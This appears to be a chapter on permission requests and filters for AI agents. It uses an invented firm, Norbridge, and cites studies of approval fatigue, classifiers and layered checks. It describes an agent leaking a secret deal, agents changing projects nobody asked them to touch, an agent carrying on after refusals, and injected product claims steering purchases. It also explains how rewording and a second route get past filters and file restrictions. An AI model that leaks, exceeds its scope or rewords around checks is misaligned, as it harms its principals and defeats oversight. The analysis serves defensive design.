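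The system must also define what happens when the user refuses a request. In CoCo, the agent can try something else. In Claude Code, a "No" without a comment normally ends the agent's current turn, but if the user adds a comment, the agent receives it as the reason and continues. A cooperative agent needs the reason to know what to change, as it does when a filter refuses something.

The program shouldn't rely on the agent to respect that reason. In 77 of the reports Zhong and colleagues studied, the restrictions on an agent's built-in file tools didn't apply to commands it could run another way. If the manager refuses the email, the program should also hold any chat message or shared document that would give the vendor the same information.

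### The approved action must be the one that runs

A request is binding if the program carries out exactly the action that the user saw. The simplest method is to store the recipient, text and attachments when the agent proposes an email, display that stored copy and send the same copy after approval, so that the agent can't edit it in between. Alternatively, the program can compute a hash of everything it displays, recompute it before sending and ask the user again if it has changed. Unless the user chose a longer duration, each approval should expire after one use so that the agent can't send the same email twice.

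When a user approves a database command in CoCo, the approval covers only the command shown, and a change to the procedure, arguments or target triggers a new request. CoCo may also request approval again for a stored procedure, a program inside the database, even after the user has chosen "Always allow", because it can't always determine what the procedure will do.

The same command can have a different effect if something it refers to has changed. A setup script can change between approval and execution, and so can a shared document linked in an email. The manager might approve a link to a harmless price list, which someone later replaces with a page about Calder. Norbridge could avoid this by attaching a fixed copy of the document and including it in the hash. The button that removes the sentence about Calder also creates a new email, so the manager should see that email before it goes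 out.

The program also has to record the user's answer correctly. In versions of Claude Code before 2.1.235, pressing Shift+Tab while writing a comment on a file request approved the action for the rest of the session and discarded the comment, even if it was an objection.

### A valid signature on the wrong purchase

Even perfect binding proves only that the user approved a particular action. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) examines this limit in AP2, a protocol for agents that buy things on a person's behalf. AP2 uses three signed records for each purchase, covering what the user wants, what is in the cart and how the user will pay. The signatures let everyone involved check that the transaction was authorised and unaltered, but they don't show why the agent chose that product.

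Merchants write the product descriptions that the agent reads. In one kind of attack, a factual claim in a description led the agent to choose a more expensive product than it otherwise would have. The cart matched the listing and every signature was valid, so the protocol had nothing to reject. The attack succeeded in 73.3% of attempts on a Gemini Flash-Lite model. It worked to some degree on all 17 Google models that Louck and colleagues tested, but succeeded in only 1.2% of attempts on one model from another company.

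Their defence checks that each item in the cart matches the listing that the agent saw. This check blocked another kind of attack, in which the cart differed from what the user was shown, and it didn't stop legitimate purchases. The check can't detect the misleading claim, because the cart and the listing agree. The defence therefore also asks the user to confirm spending that the original request didn't authorise. If the user states a budget at the start, the agent doesn't need to ask.

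The manager's approval has the same limit. A stored copy and a record of her click can prove that she approved those exact words for the vendor, but not that she had decided to disclose the acquisition or knew the agent had added it to strengthen the case for a discount. The better request at Norbridge makes that decision explicit by separating what she asked for from what the agent added. A shopping agent could similarly show the cheaper product it rejected, why it rejected it, and whether that reason came from the seller.

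### Why a typed phrase can confirm consent

Exact matching works better for confirming an action than for catching leaked secrets, because an agent can word a leak in many ways, while a user needs only one phrase to confirm. Suppose Norbridge requires the manager to type "share Calder" before the program sends an email about the deal. The program shows her the phrase, and if she wants to send the email, she has good reason to copy it exactly. If she mistypes it, the program doesn't send the email, and she can try again.

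The program should check whether her whole reply matches the phrase, ignoring differences in capitals and spacing. If it only searched for the phrase within her reply, it would also match "Don't share Calder".

Inferring consent from free text is less reliable, because the user hasn't been given a string to type. A search for "yes" would miss "Go ahead" and "fine by me", and would wrongly accept "Yes, but take out the part about Calder", which rejects the email as written. A language model would interpret these replies better than a phrase search, but it could still misjudge which action the user meant or whether a condition had been met. Most of the misses Anthropic examined in Claude Code's automatic classifier were mistakes of this kind.

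When Claude Code asks the user directly, it keeps the choice separate from any comment. If the user chooses "Yes" and adds a comment, Claude Code runs the action before passing on the comment. If a manager approved an email with the comment "but leave out the last sentence", the email would be sent with that sentence still in it. To get the change made, she would have to choose "No" and give the change as her reason.

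A typed phrase also has to come from the user. The phrase isn't secret, so the program should read it directly from the confirmation box rather than search for it in the conversation, where the agent or an injected document could have put it. A phrase that names the recipient or the secret is better than "I confirm", since the user at least has to type the fact that matters. Typing a confirmation for all 973 emails, at ten seconds each, would take the manager about 2.7 hours over the three months, so Norbridge should reserve typed confirmation for the few emails where a mistake would be serious.

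## What people do with permission requests

However well Norbridge words its requests, the manager has to answer 973 of them in three months to find three leaks. People respond less and less to something they see repeatedly, an effect psychologists call habituation. The decline in attention that results from answering many permission requests is usually called approval fatigue.

### Earlier research on warnings

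Researchers have studied how people respond to permission requests on phones and in web browsers. In 2011, an Android phone listed an app's permissions just before installing it, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of 25 others. In each group, only 17% paid attention to the list during an installation, and 42% of the laboratory group didn't know it existed. Only 3% of the people surveyed answered all three questions about permissions correctly. However, the list did help a minority, since 20% of the laboratory group could describe a time when the permissions had made them cancel.

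People heeded browser warnings much more often. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how people responded to 25.4 million warnings during ordinary browsing. Users ignored only 7.2% of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and 23.2% of Chrome's, but they ignored 70.2% of Chrome's warnings that it couldn't verify a website's identity.

Part of the reason may be that the warnings about malicious software were nearly always right, while the identity warning often appeared because a harmless site was misconfigured. Chrome also repeated the identity warning on every visit. Users dismissed the most common type of identity error more often and faster than the rarer types, as habituation would predict. An agent's permission requests are more like the identity warnings, since they are frequent and usually concern harmless actions.

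Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while they looked at repeated security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply after the second viewing and kept falling. It fell less when the warning's appearance changed. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, repeated the scans over a five-day working week and found that attention partly recovered between days, but not enough to offset the overall decline.

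In a three-week experiment on people's own mobile devices, Vance and colleagues also found that users heeded permission warnings less as the weeks passed, and that warnings lost much less of their effect when their appearance varied. Norbridge could vary its requests too, for example by changing the background colour. This might make the manager look at the email to the software vendor, but it wouldn't help her recognise the sentence about Calder as a leak.

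### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic says users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests for single actions, up from the 93% it reported when it introduced auto mode. The company suggests that many users approve by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate alone can't show it.

If Norbridge's manager approved 97% of her 973 requests, she would refuse about 29 emails. Those 29 could include all three leaks or none, so a 97% approval rate is consistent with a miss rate of either 0% or 100%. A manager who made no mistakes would approve 970 emails, or 99.7%, even though 97% already looks careless. A manager who refused 3% of emails at random would have only a 9% chance of stopping at least one of the three leaks.

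Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. This is better evidence, because it shows that people push back when a question engages them. But users expect to revise a plan, while a single command usually carries out something they have already agreed to, so even fully attentive users would reject more plans than commands. To measure how many dangerous requests people catch, a researcher has to know which requests are dangerous.

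### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured.

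Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode's classifier, which judges tool calls in place of the user, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how many commands the two disagreed on, which is enough to work out the rest of the table.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
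| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check. Requiring both the classifier and the tester to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they tended to miss the same ones.

The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. That is only slightly more than the 3% of all requests that Claude Code's users refuse. The classifier's rate didn't change. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been quicker to approve from the start. But a decline fits research on habituation. Vance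 and colleagues list an earlier online experiment in which people saw the same message many times in quick succession, and only 14% noticed at once when its contents changed.

With so many testers, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. It is less certain that people would behave the same way on their own projects. A tester loses little if a command wipes a practice project, and may want to finish the job and get paid.

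Earlier laboratory studies of browser warnings had this problem. In two of them, 20% to 45% of participants heeded a Firefox identity warning, while Akhawe and Felt found that 67% of real users heeded a later, differently worded version. In one of the laboratory studies, 46% of participants said they had ignored the warning because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to complete the task. If the testers' 13.6% rose by the same factor outside the study, it would be between 20% and 46%. This correction is very rough, but even the top of the range is far below 89%.

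The experiment shows that a person shown a plainly dangerous command may not stop it, and that the classifier was much better at recognising these commands. It measured only misses, not false alarms, and it used commands that were dangerous on their face. It doesn't show whether a person or a classifier would do better when the danger depends on context, as with the sentence "Norbridge is buying Calder on 3 March", which looks like an ordinary fact to anyone who doesn't know that the deal is secret.

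### Real sessions and standing permissions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that used manual approval with ones that used auto mode. The sessions came from users who had agreed to share their data, and Anthropic's safety systems had flagged them for review. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant harm as serious as deleting rows from a live database. Harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for scored 7 or higher in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The share was also lower with auto mode at every other level of severity.

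These percentages don't measure the risk of an ordinary session, because they also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. If the systems had flagged 100 of 10,000 sessions with manual approval and 300 of 10,000 with auto mode, the percentages would mean about six harmful sessions with manual approval and seven with auto mode. Users also chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison is consistent with the tester experiment, but it is weak evidence by itself.

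Some of the harmful actions in the manual sessions may never have prompted a permission request, because many users have permanently allowed whole classes of commands. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% had a rule with much the same effect, because it allowed a program such as Python, which can run almost any code. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

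Turning off permission requests is more convincing evidence of fatigue than the approval rate, because it takes a deliberate step. That step can be reasonable, for example when a programmer runs the agent in a sandbox with no valuable data. But a firm that chose a product that asks for approval can't assume its staff still see every request.

### Rules that users write in advance

Writing a rule could also improve people's decisions, because they decide once, before the agent is waiting for an answer. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people who didn't work in software. Each person supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, errands and travel. The agent proposed 18 actions in plain language. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven, such as buying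 a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages, went beyond the tasks.

Yan compared three ways of deciding which actions to allow. One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the tasks. Before the day began, the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

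| Result | User decides every action | Model chooses when to ask | User sets rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Approval rate when asked about an unrequested action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

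The group with rules stopped the smallest share of unrequested actions, about 20 percentage points less than the group that decided every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The gap between the group with rules and the group with the model was smaller and could be due to chance. Most required actions went ahead in all three groups. All three also reported a strong sense of control, so feeling in control was a poor indicator of how well people were protected.

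The rules stopped so little because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision for later. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when the agent asked, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. In the private-information category, "never" would have stopped every unrequested action without blocking anything the tasks required, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. Participants couldn't have known this in advance, and "ask" probably seemed the cautious option.

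The reason this group approved more of the requests it saw is less clear. People who had chosen "never" didn't receive requests in that category, which could have left a more permissive set of people to answer the rest. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the group stopped the fewest actions even when Yan counted the automatic blocks. Perhaps setting rules made people feel any remaining request was probably safe. Some also changed their minds. Before the simulated day, participants had said the agent should never take certain kinds of action, but they later approved 24 of the 56 requests for such actions.

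The results also suggest that people don't simply approve everything. Participants who decided on every action approved about 94% of the required ones and stopped nearly 60% of the others, a much better record than Anthropic's testers had. But the session was short, the descriptions were plain, and seven of the 18 requests concerned something the user hadn't asked for. People who find something to refuse that often have a reason to keep reading, whereas Norbridge's manager would find a leak far less often.

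People who saw only ten requests stopped no more unrequested actions than people who saw 18. Eighteen may be too few for fatigue to set in, so the study is weak evidence about someone who answers hundreds. A traveller may also be glad of $12 insurance they didn't request, so not every unrequested action is unwanted. No real money or data was at risk in the study. Yan recruited some of the people with rules after the other groups were complete, but the result was similar without them.

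### How programmers say they decide

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent. Another said they read nothing when a delivery was due in three hours.

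The participants were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower. Their answers are better evidence of what gets people's attention. About 77% said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Nearly everyone (98%) was more willing to grant access that only reads data. That makes sense for protecting files from damage, but less so for protecting secrets, because an agent has to read the Calder deal file before it can leak the contents. Many participants did recognise this risk, since 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

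The permissions some users granted also didn't match what they wanted. One interviewee asked an agent to change a single project but gave it access to the whole workspace, and it changed other projects too. Another gave an agent full permission, and it created extra files and edited the project's introduction. Both agents stayed within their permissions, so a gate that enforced those permissions perfectly would have passed every action. Norbridge's agent has the same freedom. It has permission to email the software vendor and to read the deal file, but nobody asked it to combine the two.

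A refusal can be just as hard to interpret. A third interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach still respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or every way of achieving the same result.

Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. A programmer who has clicked "allow" 40 times under time pressure may never have decided that the action was acceptable. This is a serious problem for any system that learns from past approvals, because the most tired users would teach it to be the most permissive.

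### What makes people agree to share data

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant. For each of several tasks, participants decided whether the assistant could share particular data with a tool, such as a travel-booking service. They could agree or refuse, permanently or just once. In a quarter of the questions, the assistant also requested data that the task didn't need, and every question included a warning that this might happen.

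Participants chose "always share" for 56% of the data in entertainment tasks but only 22% in finance. They were also more careful with obviously sensitive data, and withheld their social security number 46% of the time even when a task required it. They were much less careful with data that sounded harmless but whose purpose was unclear, and shared the name of their online workspace in 89% of cases where the task had no use for it. Almost all participants (97%) shared something unnecessary at least once.

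Participants' decisions depended heavily on whether they thought a task needed the data. They refused to share it about 62% of the time when they recognised that it was unnecessary, and agreed about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary. Such mistakes are a particular danger with a capable agent, which usually has a plausible reason for what it does. The planned acquisition is the real reason Norbridge needs sixty more software seats, so the manager may accept the sentence about Calder as part of the negotiation. However, the tasks in the study were imagined, and people might be more careful with real data at stake.

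Wu and colleagues then built a program to predict each person's permanent choices from that person's earlier answers and those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time, while always answering "share" would have been right 69% of the time. It also predicted consent for about 15% of the data that people had refused to share. Without any earlier answers from the user, the program was right 66.9% of the time, slightly less often than always answering "share". When the full program acted only on its most confident predictions, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it covered just a quarter of the requests.

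The program could save the user time, but better predictions wouldn't stop it from oversharing. It tries to predict what the user would choose, not what the task needs, so even a perfect version would share unnecessary data whenever the user would have.

### The case for keeping human approval

Even so, an automatic check may lack facts the user knows. Norbridge's manager may know that the deal became public this morning, or that the software vendor's chief executive used to run Calder. Only she can take such facts into account, unless someone has written them down where the agent or the classifier can find them. She also knows what she meant by her instructions, which Anthropic's classifier has to infer and sometimes misjudges.

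People also differ in what they are willing to share. Participants in Wu and colleagues' study split almost evenly over whether to share account credentials and employment details. No general rule could have satisfied both groups, so an agent has to find out what its own user wants.

A second reason is accountability. If the vendor learns about Calder, Norbridge's directors will want to know who decided to share the information. A named person can explain the decision and, unlike a classifier, be disciplined or sued for it. But this argument holds only if the person had a real chance to judge. If the request showed only a vague summary, or was the sixtieth that afternoon, the firm can blame the manager who approved it, but the approval did little to protect the firm.

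Permission requests are most justified for rare actions that nobody can undo. These come up too seldom to cause much fatigue, and a mistake does far more harm than an interruption. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, even though its classifier did much better than the testers. When it introduced auto mode, Anthropic also acknowledged that switching to it is "arguably a regression" for someone who already reviews every action carefully. The tester experiment suggests that such people are rare.

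Even a poor reviewer can be worth having when a leak is expensive. If each of Norbridge's three leaks would cost $200,000 and the manager catches only 13.6% of them, as the testers did, she would on average prevent 0.4 leaks in three months and save the firm about $82,000. People in Yan's study who decided every action took about eight seconds on each. At that speed, the manager would spend just over two hours on all 973 requests.

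Her workload is also lighter than the testers'. The 973 requests come to about 15 per working day, well short of the 50 after which the testers caught only 5%, and her attention should partly recover overnight. The calculation would be much worse for a programmer who answers hundreds of requests a day about commands that version control can reverse. Reviewing each of these commands prevents little harm, and the habit of approving them may carry over to a command that can't be undone.

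## Using a phrase filter to decide when to ask the user

Norbridge could spare its manager most of her permission requests by asking her only about emails that contain a listed phrase. In the invented three months, the filter matches 27 of the 1,000 outside emails, and 7 of those 27 are leaks. If each match triggered a request instead of a block, and all other emails went straight out, she would answer 27 requests instead of 973. But the other three leaks use different words, so they would go out without anyone seeing them.

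When a phrase filter decides when to ask, the user can therefore correct its false alarms but not its misses. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) distinguish systems in which the user judges each action from systems that ask the user only after software has detected a violation. A phrase filter detects violations by matching strings, so the manager can apply their knowledge of the deal only after a match.

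Office software already works this way. Google's *About DLP for Gmail* (DLP stands for data loss prevention) describes rules that search a company's outgoing email for listed words. On a match, a rule can block the email, hold it for an administrator, warn the sender or only log it. A warned sender can go back to editing or click "Send anyway". But if Google Calendar or Docs generates the email, a "warn" rule lets it go without telling the sender. The same rule blocks email from an outside app that connects to Gmail over the standard mail protocol. A firm that connects an agent to its mail system should test how a "warn" rule treats the agent's email.

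Coding agents have similar rules for commands. OpenAI's *Rules* explains how an operator can make Codex ask before running any command that starts with certain words. Its example includes a command that the rule doesn't match because one option comes earlier than expected. Anthropic says that an ask rule in Claude Code triggers a request even in auto mode, but the rule can miss commands for the same reason.

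Refusing a request can lead the agent to reword its message without any of the filter's phrases, and the program won't ask the user about the new draft. After a refusal, the program should ask about every later message to that recipient in the same task.

### A worked case with 10,000 messages

Suppose an agent writes 10,000 messages, of which 20 are leaks. Half of the leaks copy the secret's wording and half reword it. The filter catches 95% of the copied leaks and 5% of the reworded ones, and it wrongly flags 2% of the harmless messages. On average, it flags 9.5 copied leaks, 0.5 reworded ones and about 200 harmless messages, for a total of about 210.

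| Arrangement | Requests | Harmless messages blocked by the filter | Leaks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block every match | 0 | 200 | 10 |
| Ask about every match, reviewer catches 13.6% | 210 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Ask about every match, reviewer catches 90% | 210 | 0 | 9 |
| Ask about all 10,000, reviewer catches 5% | 10,000 | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands overall and 5% after 50 or more requests. Nobody measured these rates on emails, so they are only illustrative here. The 90% is an assumed rate for a hypothetical careful reader.

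Asking the user about matches stops fewer leaks than blocking them, even with the careful reader, because blocking stops all ten flagged leaks and a reviewer may approve some of them. But asking lets the 200 harmless messages through.

Asking only about matches is less clearly better than asking about everything, because the filter hides half of the leaks from the reviewer. To catch more leaks overall, the reviewer has to spot the remaining ones at more than twice the rate. That may happen, since one flagged message in 21 is a leak, compared with one in 500 overall. Reviewing only matches also takes much less time. At eight seconds per request, roughly the pace of Yan's participants, 210 requests take 28 minutes and 10,000 take 22 hours.

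### Changing one assumption at a time

The number of leaks stopped by asking is

20 × (share copied × 0.95 + share reworded × 0.05) × h,

where h is the reviewer's catch rate. The table starts from the careful reviewer and changes one assumption in each row.

| Assumption | Messages flagged | Leaks stopped by blocking | Leaks stopped by asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above, with h = 90% | 210 | 10 | 9 |
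| 10% of leaks reworded | 217 | 17.2 | 15.5 |
| 90% of leaks reworded | 202 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| False-alarm rate 0.1% | 20 | 10 | 9 |
| False-alarm rate 10% | 1,008 | 10 | 9 |
| h = 50% | 210 | 10 | 5 |
| h = 5% | 210 | 10 | 0.5 |

The reviewer's attention matters most for a firm that asks. Raising it from 5% to 90% changes the result eighteenfold, while varying the share of reworded leaks changes it about sixfold. That share matters most for a firm that blocks, and it also limits how many leaks even a perfect reviewer could stop.

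The false-alarm rate doesn't directly affect how many leaks are stopped, but it probably has a large indirect effect. A reviewer who gets 1,008 requests, 99% of them harmless, is unlikely to keep catching 90% of the leaks. The false-alarm rate also determines whether blocking every flagged message is tolerable, since at 10% the filter would stop nearly 1,000 harmless messages.

### When two miss rates multiply

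People often justify adding a second check by multiplying the checks' failure rates. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an optimistic example in which ten independent safety measures each fail one time in ten, so all ten fail together once in ten billion times.

Multiplying the miss rates requires that both checks examine every message and that either can stop it. Norbridge's current setup meets this condition because the filter blocks the emails it matches and the manager sees every other outside email. If the filter misses half of the leaks and she misses 10% of those she sees, 5% get past both, or 1 leak in 20. With phrase-triggered requests, she sees only the emails the filter flags, so a leak is stopped only if both catch it, and the catch rates multiply instead. Together they stop 50% × 90%, or 45%, and 11 of the 20 leaks get out.

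Multiplying miss rates also requires the second check to catch the same share of the leaks the first one missed as of leaks in general. Suppose the manager sees everything the filter passes, and catches 90% of copied leaks but only 10% of reworded ones, an average of 50%. The filter passes an average of 0.5 copied leaks and 9.5 reworded ones, so 0.5 × 0.1 + 9.5 × 0.9, or about 8.6, of the 20 leaks get out. Multiplying the two average miss rates predicts only 5, because it ignores that nearly all the leaks that reach her are the reworded ones she usually misses.

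Language is a simple source of such shared blind spots. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Telugu written in Latin letters, which neither a model's input filter nor its output filter can parse. At Norbridge, an English phrase list and a manager who reads no French would both miss "Norbridge rachète Calder".

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often checks on agents' actions fail together. The test applied a set of 174 pattern rules and several language models acting as judges to 560 actions that a gate should block.

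| Pair of checks | Miss rate of each | Both miss, if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent checks by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the geometric mean miss rate. For the two judges this is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge adds less than a third of an independent check. Using judges from different companies barely helped.

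This is a good argument for pairing a phrase filter with a check that works differently, but it is no guarantee. The rules missed 52.9% of actions of a kind they weren't written for. Every check missed most of the risky commands collected by another team, and the rules' misses partly overlapped with the judges'. Also, nobody in the test was adapting their wording to the checks. An extra pack of rules cut the rules' own misses by a fifth but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed, which is a reason not to simply lengthen a list.

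Yang also shows that asking the user can make a gate's miss rate look lower than it is. One judge answered "review", meaning that a person should decide, on 47 of the 560 actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those actions counted as caught and 9.8% if they counted as not stopped. With a reviewer who catches 13.6% of the actions sent for review, the miss rate would be about 8.7%. Switching between the first two ways of counting reversed five of Yang's conclusions.

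People and software can share blind spots too. If the testers and the classifier in Anthropic's experiment had missed commands independently, their miss rates imply that about 100 commands would have got past both, but 110 did. The gap is small mainly because the testers missed so many commands.

A filter can make a reviewer more likely to miss problems that the filter doesn't flag. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), 20 film readers examined breast X-rays on which a computer had marked suspicious areas, and another 19 examined the same X-rays without the marks. On cancers the computer had left unmarked, the readers with the aid made the right decision 21% of the time and those without it 46%. When the researchers excluded six cancers that were probably invisible on the films, the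 rates were 33% and 54%. The groups weren't randomly assigned, and the films included far more computer errors than usual, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Readers probably took the absence of a mark as reassurance, and a manager who sees a phrase highlighted in some emails but not in most could do the same.

Warnings may help if they are strong enough. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, telling people about the aid's drawbacks made no difference in one experiment, but a stronger warning with instructions reduced over-reliance in the next. Norbridge's program should at least avoid labelling an email "checked" when it has only searched for four entries.

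### Blocking, asking or logging

The best response to a match depends on how likely it is to be a leak (q), the cost of a leak (L), the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless message (B), the reviewer's catch rate (h) and the cost of answering a request (t). If the reviewer never refuses a harmless message, the expected costs per match are:

- blocking: (1 − q) × B
- asking: q × (1 − h) × L + t
- logging only: q × L

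The table is based on the worked case, where q is 1 in 21, and on assumed costs of $50 for a wrong block and $1 for an answer from the user. It compares a $200,000 leak about Calder with a rude word to a customer that costs the firm $100 in goodwill.

| Response | Calder leak | Rude word |
|---|---|---|
| Block | $48 | $48 |
| Ask, h = 90% | $953 | $1.50 |
| Ask, h = 13.6% | $8,230 | $5.10 |
| Log only | $9,524 | $4.80 |

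Blocking is far cheaper for the expensive secret, even though 20 of every 21 blocks are mistakes. For the rude word, asking is best if the reviewer pays attention. If not, the requests cost more than they save, and the firm may as well log the matches. The calculation treats each wrong block as a separate $50 cost, which understates the cost of blocking if staff get so annoyed that they start sending documents from personal accounts.

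The filter should block a match outright if matches are almost never innocent, or if a leak would do much more harm than the delays. Asking the user makes sense where matches are often innocent and the user has information that the software lacks, such as whether a new lawyer has joined the deal. Logging is enough where a leak would do little harm, and it is a sensible start for a phrase whose false-alarm rate nobody has measured.

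Existing products broadly follow this pattern. GitHub (2023) wrote that its scan of code for passwords and keys blocks only types with low false-positive rates. A programmer can override a block by giving a reason, or the firm can have designated reviewers decide. Google (2024) recommends using its log-only setting to judge a rule's impact before it affects staff, and Microsoft describes moving a rule from monitoring to "block with override". When an agent is blocked, a person has to make the override, since the agent could easily supply a plausible reason.

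### The rule applied to Norbridge's list

Norbridge can set a different response for recipients on its list of people who may know about the deal.

| Entry | Recipient on the deal list | Anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| "Project Heron" | log | ask a member of the deal team |
| "acquire Calder" | log | block |
| Canary | ask a member of the deal team | block |
| Access-key pattern | block | block |

The code name alone tells an outsider very little, so wrongly approving an email that contains it does less harm than wrongly approving one that contains "acquire Calder". The permission request goes to the deal team because a team member can tell whether the recipient should be on the list. "Acquire Calder" names both the target and the plan, so the filter should block emails that contain it, using whole-word matching to avoid blocking emails about Calderdale Council.

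A canary match means that the agent has copied from the deal files. This isn't always a leak, because the lawyers may be entitled to the copy, but nobody off the list is entitled to it. No recipient needs an access key by email. Before blocking emails that match the key pattern, Norbridge could run the pattern over last year's email to check whether any supplier's part numbers have the same format. This would reveal false alarms without putting a live key at risk.

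These settings would block the agent's first draft to the software vendor but not the second. To catch the second, Norbridge needs a trigger that doesn't depend on wording. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) describes how a manager at the health company Garner set Claude Code never to automatically approve a message to another person. Wang and colleagues recommend deciding whether to ask the user based on the action's risk. They cite a research system, RTBAS, that stopped every targeted attack in controlled experiments with a 2% loss of usefulness, but none of the 21 products they surveyed used this approach.

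For Norbridge, a good trigger would be any email the agent writes to someone outside the company after opening the deal files. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 messages in the worked case meet this condition, including all 20 leaks. The careful reviewer would then stop 18 leaks instead of 9 but would have to review about twice as many requests. The reviewer who catches 13.6% would stop fewer than three. This trigger would still miss a leak if the agent learned about Calder from a colleague's email and never opened the files.
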